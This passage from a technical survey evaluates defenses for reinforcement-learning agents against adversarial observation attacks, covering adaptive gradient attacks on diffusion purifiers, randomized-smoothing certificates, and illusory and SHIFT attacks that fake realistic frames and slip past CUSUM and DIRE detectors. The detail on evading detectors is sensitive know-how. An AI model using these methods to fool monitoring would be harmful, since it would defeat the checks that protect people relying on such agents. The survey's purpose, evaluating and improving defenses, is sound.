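The attacker should optimize the loss of the complete agent, averaged over its randomness:

J(s̃) = E over z of [ loss( π(D(s̃, z)) ) ]

Here z stands for all the random numbers the defense draws, and π includes the deployed agent's rule for choosing actions, such as the maximin rule. The attacker estimates the gradient of J by averaging over many draws of z. To save memory, the attacker can store only some of the cleaner's intermediate images and recompute the rest. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real step forward and use a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient.

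A second attack should not use gradients. It tries a perturbation, observes the agent's choice and keeps the changes that help the attack. If this cruder search does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradients are faulty.

In reinforcement learning, the test also needs an attacker trained against the deployed agent, because the most damaging attack may take many steps to have its effect. This attacker should have access to any information the defense keeps from earlier steps. In Venkatesh and colleagues' grid world, attackers with access to the belief set did far more damage than those without it.

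Evaluators can check some aspects of an attack search without designing a new attack. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best attack can never get weaker as ε grows. At half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every screen the same shade of gray, which leaves the agent blind. If an attack at that budget doesn't reduce the score to that of a blind agent, the search has missed a stronger attack.

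Random defenses also give the attacker repeated chances. If an altered image fools a classifier on 10% of runs, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In a game, the attacker gets a new chance at every step because the agent cleans a new screen each time.

### Image classifiers from 2018 to 2024

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which are hard for an attacker to use. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the broken defenses, PixelDefend, cleaned images with a generative model, and its accuracy under attack fell to 9%.

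Diffusion models revived the idea. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, added noise to an image, removed it with a diffusion model, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they reported about 71% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. They attacked the full system, but with a memory-saving method that only approximates the gradient.

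Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked the same defense using a shortened copy of the cleaning process, which let them calculate the copy's gradient in full and average it over random draws. Accuracy fell to about 47% with one classifier and 51% with a larger one, so the earlier test had overstated the defense's accuracy under attack by 20 to 24 percentage points.

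*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that different random cleanings of one image can have gradients that point in conflicting directions, so their average may be a poor guide for an attacker. Its attack concentrates on the cleanings that are easiest to attack. It also scores each altered image over several runs, to account for an attacker who resubmits it.

### Purification in 2025 and 2026

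In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that a gradient attack on the full system changes the output of the diffusion model that cleans the images, so the model can turn an altered image into a clean-looking one that the classifier mislabels. They also found errors in the gradient code behind earlier tests. With correct gradients and repeated runs, the defense failed. A majority vote over several cleaned copies restored some robustness, but they found perturbations that defeated the vote too.

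Weak tests continued to appear. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested purification against attacks that alter an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. The attack minimizes

λ · ℓ₂(x′, x) − Σₖ yₖ · log fₖ(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct label and f the classifier's probabilities. (The second term has the sign of an ordinary classification loss, which an attacker should maximize, so the printed formula probably contains a sign error.) The classifier receives x′ directly, and the diffusion model appears nowhere in the formula. Amerehi and Healy report that purification improved accuracy under attack by up to 772% relative to the undefended classifier. If their code follows the formula, this figure measures how well purification removes perturbations designed for a different system. Lin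 and colleagues' 2026 tests on shopping pages likewise used an attacker who did not know about the cleaner.

Past results give little reason to trust a purification score unless the attack included the purifier, used correct gradients and allowed for repeated attempts. Cleaning can still help, since Lee and Kim's lower figures are far above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended classifier. Game screens may also be easier to clean than photographs, because real screens vary much less.

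### The same gap in an Atari agent

In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) measured how much a test result can change when the attack accounts for a defense's noise. (They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who tested DMBP on driving.) Their agent, S-DQN, makes many copies of each observation, adds different Gaussian noise to each, denoises them all and takes the action that wins a majority vote. They attacked it with ordinary PGD and with a version that adds the same kind of noise to the perturbed screen and calculates the gradient through the denoiser. The budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, and each attacked score is an average over five episodes.

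| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Noise-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

In Freeway, S-DQN looked almost perfectly robust under ordinary PGD, but noise-aware PGD pushed its score far below the about 21 points that an agent earns by always moving forward. Averaged over the three games, ordinary PGD reduced the reward by 23.6% and noise-aware PGD reduced it by 61.8%.

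PA-AD was less sensitive to the change, removing 48.1% of the reward in its original form and 55.4% in its noise-aware form. But in Freeway, the noise-aware PA-AD left the agent 13.0 points, while the simpler noise-aware PGD left it 6.6. A learned attacker that plans ahead can be the weaker test if its training goes badly, so a defender should report the worst result over several attacks.

Results in Pong differed little between the attacks. Sun and Zheng used Pong to test which parts of DP-DQN matter, and they might have found something different in Freeway.

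### What DP-DQN's attackers could see

Sun and Zheng assume an attacker who knows the agent's policy, but they train against a weaker one. The PGD attack they use in training minimizes Q(s, π(s̃)), where π is the greedy rule. It does not account for the cleaner or the maximin rule, so they never train DP-DQN against an attack on the full agent they deploy.

The appendix describes the test attacks briefly. PGD uses the same objective and takes 10 steps in both training and testing. Sun and Zheng don't state whether π in the tests means the greedy rule or the complete agent, and they don't mention the diffusion model when they describe PGD, MinBest and PA-AD.

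The greedy rule seems the more likely reading for PGD and MinBest. An attack on the complete agent would need gradients through the diffusion model. The appendix lists the cleaner's settings in detail but gives neither a method for computing these gradients nor a number of random draws to average over. PA-AD is harder to judge because its director may have learned from the fully defended agent's rewards. That would make the attack partly adaptive even if its actor computed the pixel changes from the bare Q-network.

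The computation required may explain the omission for DP-DQN-O. With 30 reverse steps and four cleaned images, the agent runs the diffusion network 120 times per action. A 10-step PGD attack on the whole agent would need 1,200 forward and backward passes through that network for every frame, or 24,000 if it averaged over 20 random draws. Attacking DP-DQN-F would take much less computation. In Freeway at 15/255, it used four steps per image, so the same attack would need 160 passes without averaging and 3,200 with it.

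DP-DQN's flat scores could mean either that its cleaner works very well or that the attacks never reach the policy. In Pong, DP-DQN-O averaged 19.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 without an attack, and exactly the same in five of the nine attack conditions. In Freeway, DP-DQN-F scored slightly better under PGD at 15/255 than at 1/255, and under PA-AD at 3/255 than at 1/255. Sun and Zheng tested budgets only up to 15/255, where the score had not collapsed, so they did not show that their attacks could defeat DP-DQN at any budget.

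The agent commits first in Sun and Zheng's model, but tuning DP-DQN-F's denoiser to each attack in Pong let the defender move last, which also favored the defense. A fair test would fix one setting for all attacks and then let each attacker optimize against it.

DP-DQN may still be robust. Real Pong screens differ from one another by more than a perturbation of 15/255 can erase, so a perfect denoiser would resist any attack of that size. In the published tests, DP-DQN's diffusion model removed perturbations that probably targeted only the Q-network. No one has tested whether an attacker can push the diffusion model toward the wrong real screen.

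### What DMBP's attackers could see

Yang and Xu included their cleaner, DMBP, in the attack. Their formulas define the attack as the most harmful observation within the noise limit, but the attacker in their experiments only picks whichever of 20 random samples is most harmful after cleaning. The README in their code repository lists separate evaluation scripts for agents with and without DMBP, which fits this description.

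This search can miss much of the damage that the worst perturbation would do. Suppose a robot's Q-value depends equally on each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings, and shifting one reading by the full budget lowers the Q-value by 1. The worst perturbation shifts all 17 readings and lowers the Q-value by 17. The most damaging of 20 random draws lowers it by about 4.4 on average, roughly a quarter as much. One gradient calculation would find the worst perturbation.

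The computation required is a weaker excuse for not attacking the whole defended agent with DMBP than with DP-DQN-O, because DMBP has only 10 diffusion steps and works on short lists of numbers. It also averages 50 cleaned versions of each observation, which removes most of the randomness that would otherwise disturb the gradient. An attacker could follow that gradient, or train a network to choose perturbations based on the last four reconstructed states. The network could learn to push the reconstruction gradually away from the true state.

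The undefended policies also faced a 20-sample attack, so the comparison between policies with and without DMBP is reasonably fair. The absolute scores are probably too high in both cases. The results under random noise don't depend on an attacker's skill, so they are better evidence for DMBP.

### A guarantee that covers every attack

A defender can avoid having to answer each new attack by proving a lower bound on reward that holds against every attack within a budget. The technique, randomized smoothing, relies on randomness that the agent adds itself. It came from image classification, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended it to whole episodes in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

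In a single decision, the agent adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its observation. Without an attack, it receives a random point from a distribution centered on the true state s. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the center to s + δ but cannot predict the noise. If δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the agent often receives an input that it could just as well have received without the attack.

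The overlap limits the damage. Suppose some good outcome has probability p without an attack. If the length of δ is at most B, the outcome's probability under attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Length here means ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an outcome with a 99% chance, the guarantee falls as follows:

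| Length of the perturbation | Guaranteed chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5σ | 97% |
| σ | 91% |
| 2σ | 63% |
| 3σ | 25% |

The argument holds however a denoiser, a diffusion model or a Q-network processes the result after the agent adds the noise, even if the attacker knows every detail of these components. It also holds if their gradients are hidden, because the proof doesn't involve running an attack.

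The bound is harder to prove for a whole episode because the attacker can adapt. After seeing where earlier noise has led the agent, the attacker can use more of the budget in the most promising states. The perturbations therefore depend on the noise, and the single-step proof no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds against such an attacker. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) summarizes the proof as transforming any adaptive attacker into one who uses the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. The formula then holds for the whole episode, with B as the total length of all perturbations.

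If the attacker can change the observation by an ℓ2 length of up to ε at each of H steps, the total ℓ2 length is at most B = ε√H. The outcome can be, for example, "the agent scores at least 15 points", and a defender can estimate its probability p by running the noisy agent many times without an attack.

### Why the agent needs a denoiser

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes the observation harder to use. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents, which added noise only after training, lost much of their clean reward. S-DQN puts a denoising network in front of a Q-network that has already finished training, and trains only the denoiser. The loss has two parts:

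loss = λ₁ · (mean squared error of the restored screen) + λ₂ · (Bellman error)

The first part of the denoiser's training objective rewards accurate restoration. The second compares the Q-value of the restored screen with a target calculated from the clean next screen, which trains the denoiser to preserve the details that affect decisions. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two parts. The denoiser is an ordinary convolutional network that restores a screen in one pass.

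The table gives average rewards over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaled so that a plain DQN gets 1 without an attack and 0 under attack. The attack budget is 0.05 per pixel, and the smoothed agents faced the noise-aware attacks.

| Agent | No attack | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain DQN, noise only | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain DQN, noise and denoiser | 0.989 | 0.377 | 0.442 |
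| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| RADIAL, noise only | 0.310 | 0.240 | 0.265 |
| RADIAL, noise and denoiser | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.669 |

Noise alone cut RADIAL's clean reward by two-thirds and barely helped under attack. With the denoiser, RADIAL kept its clean reward and more than doubled its reward under both attacks. The best agent combined a trained defense with a denoiser, as in Yang and Xu's tests of RORL with DMBP.

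Sun and colleagues also built S-PPO for continuous actions. It needs no denoiser, because PPO tolerates noise better and the policy trains with noise from the start. At each step, S-PPO takes the median of the actions chosen for many noisy copies of the observation. On two simulated robots, adding this method to an existing trained defense raised the defense's worst scaled reward across four attacks from 0.266 to 0.604.

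### How much the guarantees cover

Sun and colleagues prove one guarantee for S-DQN's individual actions and another for its reward over an episode, but the proofs cover much smaller attacks than the experiments do.

For a single action, let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares of the two leading actions. No perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can change the winner. An earlier method, CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), averages Q-values instead of counting votes, so its radius depends on the range of values the Q-network can produce. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the radius is 0.086 if the values lie between -3.5 and 3.5, but only 0.007 if they lie between -10 and 10. CROP estimates the range from sampled play, and an estimate that is too narrow overstates the guarantee. Votes always lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem.

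The agent can only estimate the vote shares. Sun and colleagues use 100 noisy copies and a 95% confidence level for each share, so they lower the estimate of p₁ and raise that of p₂ by about 0.12. Even if all 100 copies vote for the same action, R is then only 1.16σ, or 0.116 at the σ of 0.1 they used in Pong and Freeway. The smallest budget in Sun and Zheng's Atari tests allows every pixel to change by one brightness step. On an 84 × 84 screen, that gives a perturbation of length up to 84/255, or about 0.33, which the guarantee for a single action doesn't cover. Covering it would take about six million unanimous copies with this confidence bound, or about 6,000 with an exact one.

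To bound the reward, Sun and colleagues run 1,000 noisy episodes without an attack and sort them by score. Their formula guarantees that the median score under attack is at least the score at a lower percentile of these runs. At a total perturbation length of σ, this is roughly the 14th percentile. At 2σ it is the 2nd, and at 3σ it is the worst of the 1,000 runs. Larger perturbations need far more runs. At 5σ, the defender would expect to see a score as low as the guaranteed one only once in about 3.5 million episodes.

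With σ at 0.1, the limit of 3σ allows a total perturbation length of 0.3 over the whole game. An attacker exceeds it by changing every pixel in a single frame by one brightness step. In the experiments, the attacker could add a perturbation of length 4.2, or 42σ, to every frame. S-DQN has higher certified rewards than earlier smoothed agents, but its scores against those attacks, like any other defense's, depend on how good the attacks were.

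The reward guarantee also applies to a slightly different agent from the usual S-DQN. In the 1,000 certified episodes, the agent acts on one noisy copy of the observation per step, whereas S-DQN normally takes a vote over many. Voting would average out the randomness that the proof relies on.

DP-DQN-F also adds Gaussian noise before cleaning, so the same kind of proof applies to it. The largest noise level tested was σ = 10/255 per pixel. An attack that changes every pixel by 15/255 has a length of at least 126σ, and the guaranteed probability at that distance is effectively zero.

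Smoothing works better with a few sensor readings than with thousands of pixels, but the perturbations in a long episode still add up and exceed the budget. Suppose an agent balancing a pole adds noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2 to each of its four readings, and the attacker shifts each reading by 0.05. The perturbation at each step has a Euclidean length of 0.1, or σ/2, and the combined length over all steps reaches 3σ after 36 steps.

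### Newer certificates

Mu and colleagues (2024) developed ReCePS, which directly computes a lower bound on the average reward. It finds the lowest average reward among all distributions of episodes that are close enough to the unattacked one. These include every distribution the attacker can produce and some the attacker can't, so the bound is valid but may be too low. Using this larger set makes the search a convex problem with two unknowns, which standard software can solve using sampled episodes.

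Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to agents that dislike risk. (They are a different group from those behind CAR-DQN and CaDiff.) In place of the average return, they bound

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β below 0

For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A policy that earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has a mean of 5, but its risk-averse value at β = -0.2 is only 2.8. A guarantee on this quantity is more useful when a bad episode does more harm than a good one can make up for.

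To use the bound, they must convert the attacker's budget into a distance between distributions. If the sum of the absolute changes is at most ε, the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, is at most

2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that an early change affects everything that follows, but that doesn't rule out a more harmful attack spread over several steps. The stronger justification is Kumar and colleagues' proof that an adaptive attacker does no better than one who uses the whole perturbation budget at the start.

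Li and colleagues tested policies on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-repair problem, with σ at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. On Lunar Lander, they considered budgets up to ε = 1. The formula gives a distance of 0.38 at ε = 0.05 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2, where 1 means no overlap. Over most of the tested range, the bound therefore assumes that the attacker can replace nearly every episode with one of the worst. Li and colleagues estimate the expected value at 99% confidence but don't report how many episodes they sampled. Their pseudocode applies the exponential after every step, while the formula applies it once to the total return, so code that follows the pseudocode would bound a different quantity.

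Policies trained with some aversion to risk generally had higher guarantees than policies trained only for average reward, especially at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the guarantees improved as the training β went from -0.3 to -0.7, then fell at -0.8. The repair problem, in which a machine wears out on a scale from 0 to 10, suggests why. Repairing the machine early costs 2, and waiting until it fails costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs at a lower level of wear, so a slightly false reading of a badly worn machine still leads to a repair. An agent that is too cautious pays for unnecessary repairs.

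## Attacks that show a realistic but false scene

A denoiser moves an observation toward the real screens in its training data, and many detectors flag observations that look unlike normal ones, so both rely on altered observations looking abnormal. Noise makes a Pong screen look abnormal, but an attacker can instead show a real Pong screen with the ball in a different place. A perfect single-image denoiser returns the valid screen closest to its input, so it would leave this false screen unchanged, and the policy would move the paddle to the wrong place.

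An attacker who moves the ball leaves most pixels unchanged but changes a few by far more than 15 gray levels, which exceeds the usual perturbation budget.

### Rotation, blur and brightness

An attack can exceed the perturbation budget and still fail to defeat a denoiser. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) rotated, shifted, blurred and brightened whole Atari screens, which requires no knowledge of the agent's policy. In Pong, rotating the screen by three degrees lowered a plain agent's score to -20.6, and a slight blur lowered it to -21.

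Agents trained to resist perturbations did little better. In Pong, SA-DQN lost every point under rotation, shifts and brightness changes, and blur lowered its score by about 80% of the maximum possible drop. In BankHeist, another Atari game, blur hardly affected SA-DQN but reduced RADIAL's score by 98.5%.

Korkmaz concludes that training agents against small perturbations makes them less robust to other changes than ordinary training does. The best evidence is a range of brightness changes that barely affected an ordinarily trained agent but made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse. The main comparison is less informative because the ordinarily trained agents suffered at least 96% of the possible loss in every test, so the adversarially trained agents could hardly have done worse.

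Sun and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, tried four of these changes against DMBP, which reconstructs the true state from recent history.

| Change | Pong: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP | Freeway: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | -21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | -21 | -20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | -20 | -18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
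| Shift by 1 pixel | -21 | -21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

DMBP undid most of the damage in Pong. Sun and colleagues explain that rotating or brightening the screen leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, so the altered screen still contains the information the agent needs.

Blur may be an exception. Korkmaz replaced each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, and a 3 × 3 median filter erases anything that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels. It would probably erase Pong's ball from the reduced 84 × 84 screen. If Sun and colleagues used the same filter, DMBP's score of 20 means it could follow the ball from history alone.

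For larger rotations and shifts, they fine-tuned DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted screens. DMBP then scored 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels in one direction and one in the other. A defender can prepare for these changes because there are only a few simple kinds.

### When detection is impossible

An attacker who wants to avoid detection must make the whole sequence of observations look normal, not just each frame. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, derive a limit on what any detector can achieve from the agent's observations and actions. Let α be the chance of a false alarm in a normal episode, and β the chance of missing an attacked one. Every detector satisfies

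α · log( α/(1 − β) ) + (1 − α) · log( (1 − α)/β ) ≤ KL( normal ‖ attacked )

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of normal and attacked sequences. If this divergence is zero, the detection rate 1 − β must equal the false-alarm rate α, so the detector does no better than guessing, even with more computing power or a longer memory.

When the distributions differ only slightly, a detector can catch only a limited share of attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode, the detection rate is at most about 13% for a divergence of 0.1 and about 65% for a divergence of 1. The divergence adds up over time, so long attacks are harder to hide unless the imitation is perfect. An attacker who adds 0.001 per step reaches a divergence of 1 after 1,000 steps.

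Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate a perfect imitation with a one-step task that starts in state A one-third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time. The attacker can hide this change by always reporting B in state A but reporting A only half the time in state B. The agent then sees A one-third of the time, as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6.

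This attack depends on the starting state being random. If the agent knew the starting state and the environment were deterministic, it could calculate every later state from its own actions, and any false report would contradict the calculation. DMBP assumes that the agent knows the starting state, which removes one of the attacker's main opportunities.

### Tests of illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on four simulated control tasks. In the perfect version, the agent sees a mirror image of its true starting state, followed by a simulation that responds correctly to its actions. In the learned version, the attacker gives up some damage to lower the chance of detection and stays within a perturbation budget. They compared both versions with the learned attack of Zhang and colleagues, which is trained without regard to detection.

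The detector combined a learned model of the environment's dynamics with CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time. It was set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. Each cell gives the agent's reward, with the detection rate in brackets.

| Task | No attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -189 (3.2%) | -1,387 (100%) | -980 (3.6%) | -1,205 (3.0%) |
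| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | -1,644 (100%) | -241 (0%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | -762 (95.6%) | -261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as it flagged normal episodes, as the theory predicts. Avoiding detection weakened the attack slightly in CartPole but greatly in Hopper, where the perfect attack removed only 29% of the reward.

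The learned attacks may be easier to catch than the table suggests. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted them to this detector's sensitivity, so another detector might catch more of them. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1% of normal ones. The false observations may have followed the predicted physics too closely. If so, a detector that also flagged unusually small errors could have caught them.

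Ten people also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. They marked 34% of normal videos as suspicious, 32% of those with learned illusory attacks, and 81% of those with Zhang and colleagues' attack. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the first two figures.

### Generating false frames

The control tasks have at most 17 numbers per observation, and Sun and colleagues consider illusory attacks impractical for images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to produce false frames. The model learns from normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the previous four. SHIFT then steers the model toward frames that would make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A separate network steers it away from frames that look unrealistic.

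SHIFT has two variants:

- **SHIFT-O** bases each false frame on the real history. In a driving simulator, it removed pedestrians and bicycles from a crosswalk and left the rest of the street in place.
- **SHIFT-I** bases each false frame on the frames the agent has already seen, so the agent follows an imagined sequence of events. In the same situation, the agent saw a view from beyond the crosswalk while the car was still in front of it.

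SHIFT-O's changes can be tiny. In Freeway, its frames scored closer to the true ones on a standard measure of image similarity than frames with PGD noise of 1/255 did. Such measures are computed over the whole image, so one missing or added car has little effect on the score.

### Results against six agents

Sun and colleagues tested a plain DQN and five defended agents, with ten runs per condition. The table shows the results for SHIFT-O. The first number in each cell is the score when the attacker changes every frame, and the second is the score when it changes only a quarter of them, picking moments when the choice of action matters most.

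| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| Plain DQN | -21 / -20.8 | 1.2 / 19.6 | -354 / 55.0 | 9.8 / 20.8 |
| SA-DQN | -21 / -20.8 | 19.4 / 27.6 | -375 / 62.2 | 5.4 / 6.7 |
| WocaR | -21 / -21 | 20.2 / 26.8 | -300 / -38.4 | 5.2 / 20.7 |
| CAR-DQN | -20.8 / -20 | 10.2 / 20.8 | -335 / 61.4 | 0.9 / 20.7 |
| DP-DQN | -20.6 / -9.2 | 21.8 / 28.0 | -116 / 64.0 | 18.8 / 17.8 |
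| DMBP | -14.0 / -9.8 | 22.0 / 31.0 | -185 / 65.4 | 20.8 / 22.8 |

When every frame was attacked, no defense preserved much of the agent's performance. DP-DQN, which scored at least 18 in Pong under every norm-bounded attack, fell to -20.6. DMBP had the best Pong score, -14.0, but still lost most points. In Freeway, both scored about 22, barely more than an agent that always moves forward.

The defenses held up better in some games when the attacker altered only a quarter of the frames. In Freeway, DMBP kept 31.0 of 34.1 points, while the plain DQN fell to 19.6. DP-DQN scored 28.0, close to its score without an attack. In Doom, DMBP kept 65.4 of 75.4 points, but the plain DQN kept 55.0, so the defense added only 10.4. DMBP kept much less in two other Atari games. It scored 54 in BankHeist, compared with 680 for an unattacked DQN, and 4,300 in RoadRunner, compared with 13,500 without an attack.

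SHIFT-I usually did more damage. With every frame steered toward a harmful action, no agent scored above -20.6 in Pong, -302 in Doom or 6.2 in AirSim. Steering only a quarter of the frames barely helped the defender, with DMBP scoring -20.2 in Pong and 14.6 in Freeway. Even at this rate, the agent never gets a true frame to correct its beliefs, because SHIFT-I shows imagined frames between the steered ones to keep the false scene consistent.

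The results did not depend on Q-learning. On the highway task, a PPO policy with DMBP scored 22.5 without an attack, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I with every frame attacked.

Stronger attacks of this kind probably exist. In Freeway, DMBP scored 13.8 when SHIFT-I steered 15% of frames and 19.2 when it steered all of them, so an attacker allowed to steer every frame could have done more damage by steering fewer. SHIFT also picks each frame only for its immediate effect. The printed algorithm steers by the policy's response to a false frame and makes no reference to the cleaner, so an attack optimized against the whole defended agent might be stronger.

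### Tests with detectors

The median-deviation rule and CUSUM missed both variants of SHIFT in Freeway, because SHIFT hardly changes the distance between successive frames.

Sun and colleagues also tried DIRE, a test for images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to restore it and measures how much the result differs from the original. The difference is usually smaller for generated images than for real ones. The table shows the share of frames flagged by a classifier trained on these differences.

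| Game | Ordinary generated frames | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Freeway | 95.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

They suspect that steering a frame toward a harmful action makes it harder for the diffusion model to restore, so the frame's restoration error resembles that of a real frame. But the classifier had trained only on clean frames and ordinary generated ones. A defender could generate SHIFT frames and train the classifier on those too, which they did not try.

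The way realism is measured also favors SHIFT. The main evidence that SHIFT's frames look real is a low autoencoder error, but the attack uses an autoencoder's error to steer its frames, so it optimizes for a low error.

None of these tests compared a frame with a prediction based on the agent's past frames and actions, as the detector by Lin, Liu and colleagues does. That detector might catch SHIFT-O when a pedestrian suddenly vanishes. It would probably struggle with SHIFT-I, whose false frames follow from earlier false ones.

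### What the attacker needs

Sun and colleagues call SHIFT policy-agnostic because an attacker can use the same diffusion model against different agents in one environment. The attacker still needs the agent's policy and Q-function to steer the frames, and must train a new diffusion model for each environment. The attacker must also know the true state in real time and be able to replace whole frames before the agent sees them.

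These requirements are hard to meet in an attack on a real car. Someone who had compromised the link between the camera and the computer could read the true images and replace them, but someone with only a sticker or a laser pointer could not. The attacker would also need a copy of the car's policy and enough footage from similar roads to train the model.

Producing one false frame takes about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.02 seconds for PGD and about five seconds for an older diffusion design. Sun and colleagues consider 0.2 seconds fast enough for real-time attacks, but this depends on the task. An Atari game at normal speed shows 60 frames per second, so an agent that acts every four frames has about 0.07 seconds per decision. A car at 50 kilometers per hour travels 2.8 meters in 0.2 seconds, and a delay in the camera feed could itself reveal the attack. Faster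 hardware would reduce the delay and the protection it gives.

### Changing the meaning, matching history and staying near the truth

Sun and colleagues compare attacks by whether they change the meaning of the scene, match the history the agent has seen, and stay close to the true sequence of states. They argue that existing attacks do only two of these three things well.

| Attack | Changes meaning | Matches history | Stays near the truth |
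|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel noise, slight rotation | no | yes | yes |
| SHIFT-O | yes | imperfectly | yes |
| SHIFT-I | yes | yes | no |

They call this a fundamental trilemma but leave open whether an attack can have all three properties. Some situations seem to allow it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the attacker hides the pedestrian from the first frame in which they would appear. An empty road fits everything the agent has seen, and the false image differs from the true one only in a small area. But the change alters the meaning of the scene, because the car no longer has a reason to brake.

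An agent with a good memory has a chance of defending against SHIFT-O, because objects that vanish or jump contradict earlier frames. SHIFT-I avoids these contradictions, but Sun and colleagues note that seeing a single true state before the attack succeeded would reveal the attack to the agent.

A second sensor that the attacker cannot alter could supply that information. A wheel sensor would show that the car had not yet reached the crosswalk, which would expose SHIFT-I's imagined trip. The wheel sensor would not help against SHIFT-O, which removes the pedestrian but leaves the car's position unchanged. The car would then need an independent way to detect the pedestrian, such as radar.

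Occasional trusted readings may also come too late. If a trusted reading arrives at random on 5% of steps, a 20-step attack has a 64% chance of overlapping with at least one, but a five-step attack has only a 23% chance, and a car can hit someone within five steps.

Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise call for hardware-level and system-level protection. For example, a camera could sign its images cryptographically, so that the computer rejects any image altered in transit. This would stop an attacker who intercepts the images, but not one who controls the camera or changes what is in front of it.

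### Defenses proposed in 2026

Research in 2026 has produced ideas that could help, but not yet a tested defense against SHIFT. Two papers study agents that learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks that make such an agent's internal representation resemble a different state, but it limits the change to each pixel and deliberately excludes attacks that alter information about the true state. *CIVA* (2026) focuses on finding strong attacks because researchers need to understand these before they can defend such agents.

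*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) trains a detector against attackers who falsify travel times on a road network. The detector receives the same false times as the vehicles. Its training penalizes false alarms and the number of vehicles still on the road, while the attacker learns to exploit the detector's weaknesses. A similar approach might improve on the DIRE classifier, which was not trained on SHIFT frames, but training cannot overcome the limit that Franzmeyer and colleagues derived.

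Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who replaces the agent's entire stream of observations with a simulation, much as SHIFT-I does. Their detector checks whether the observations fit the agent's Q-function. For each state and action, it averages

Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′)

over all visits, where r is the reward and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. With an accurate Q-function and no attack, this average is close to zero. If the attacker's simulation gets the odds of the next state wrong, the average shifts.

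Rani and Franceschetti prove that the detector catches the attack without false alarms, with high probability given enough observations, if

Φ > 2(1 + γ) · e

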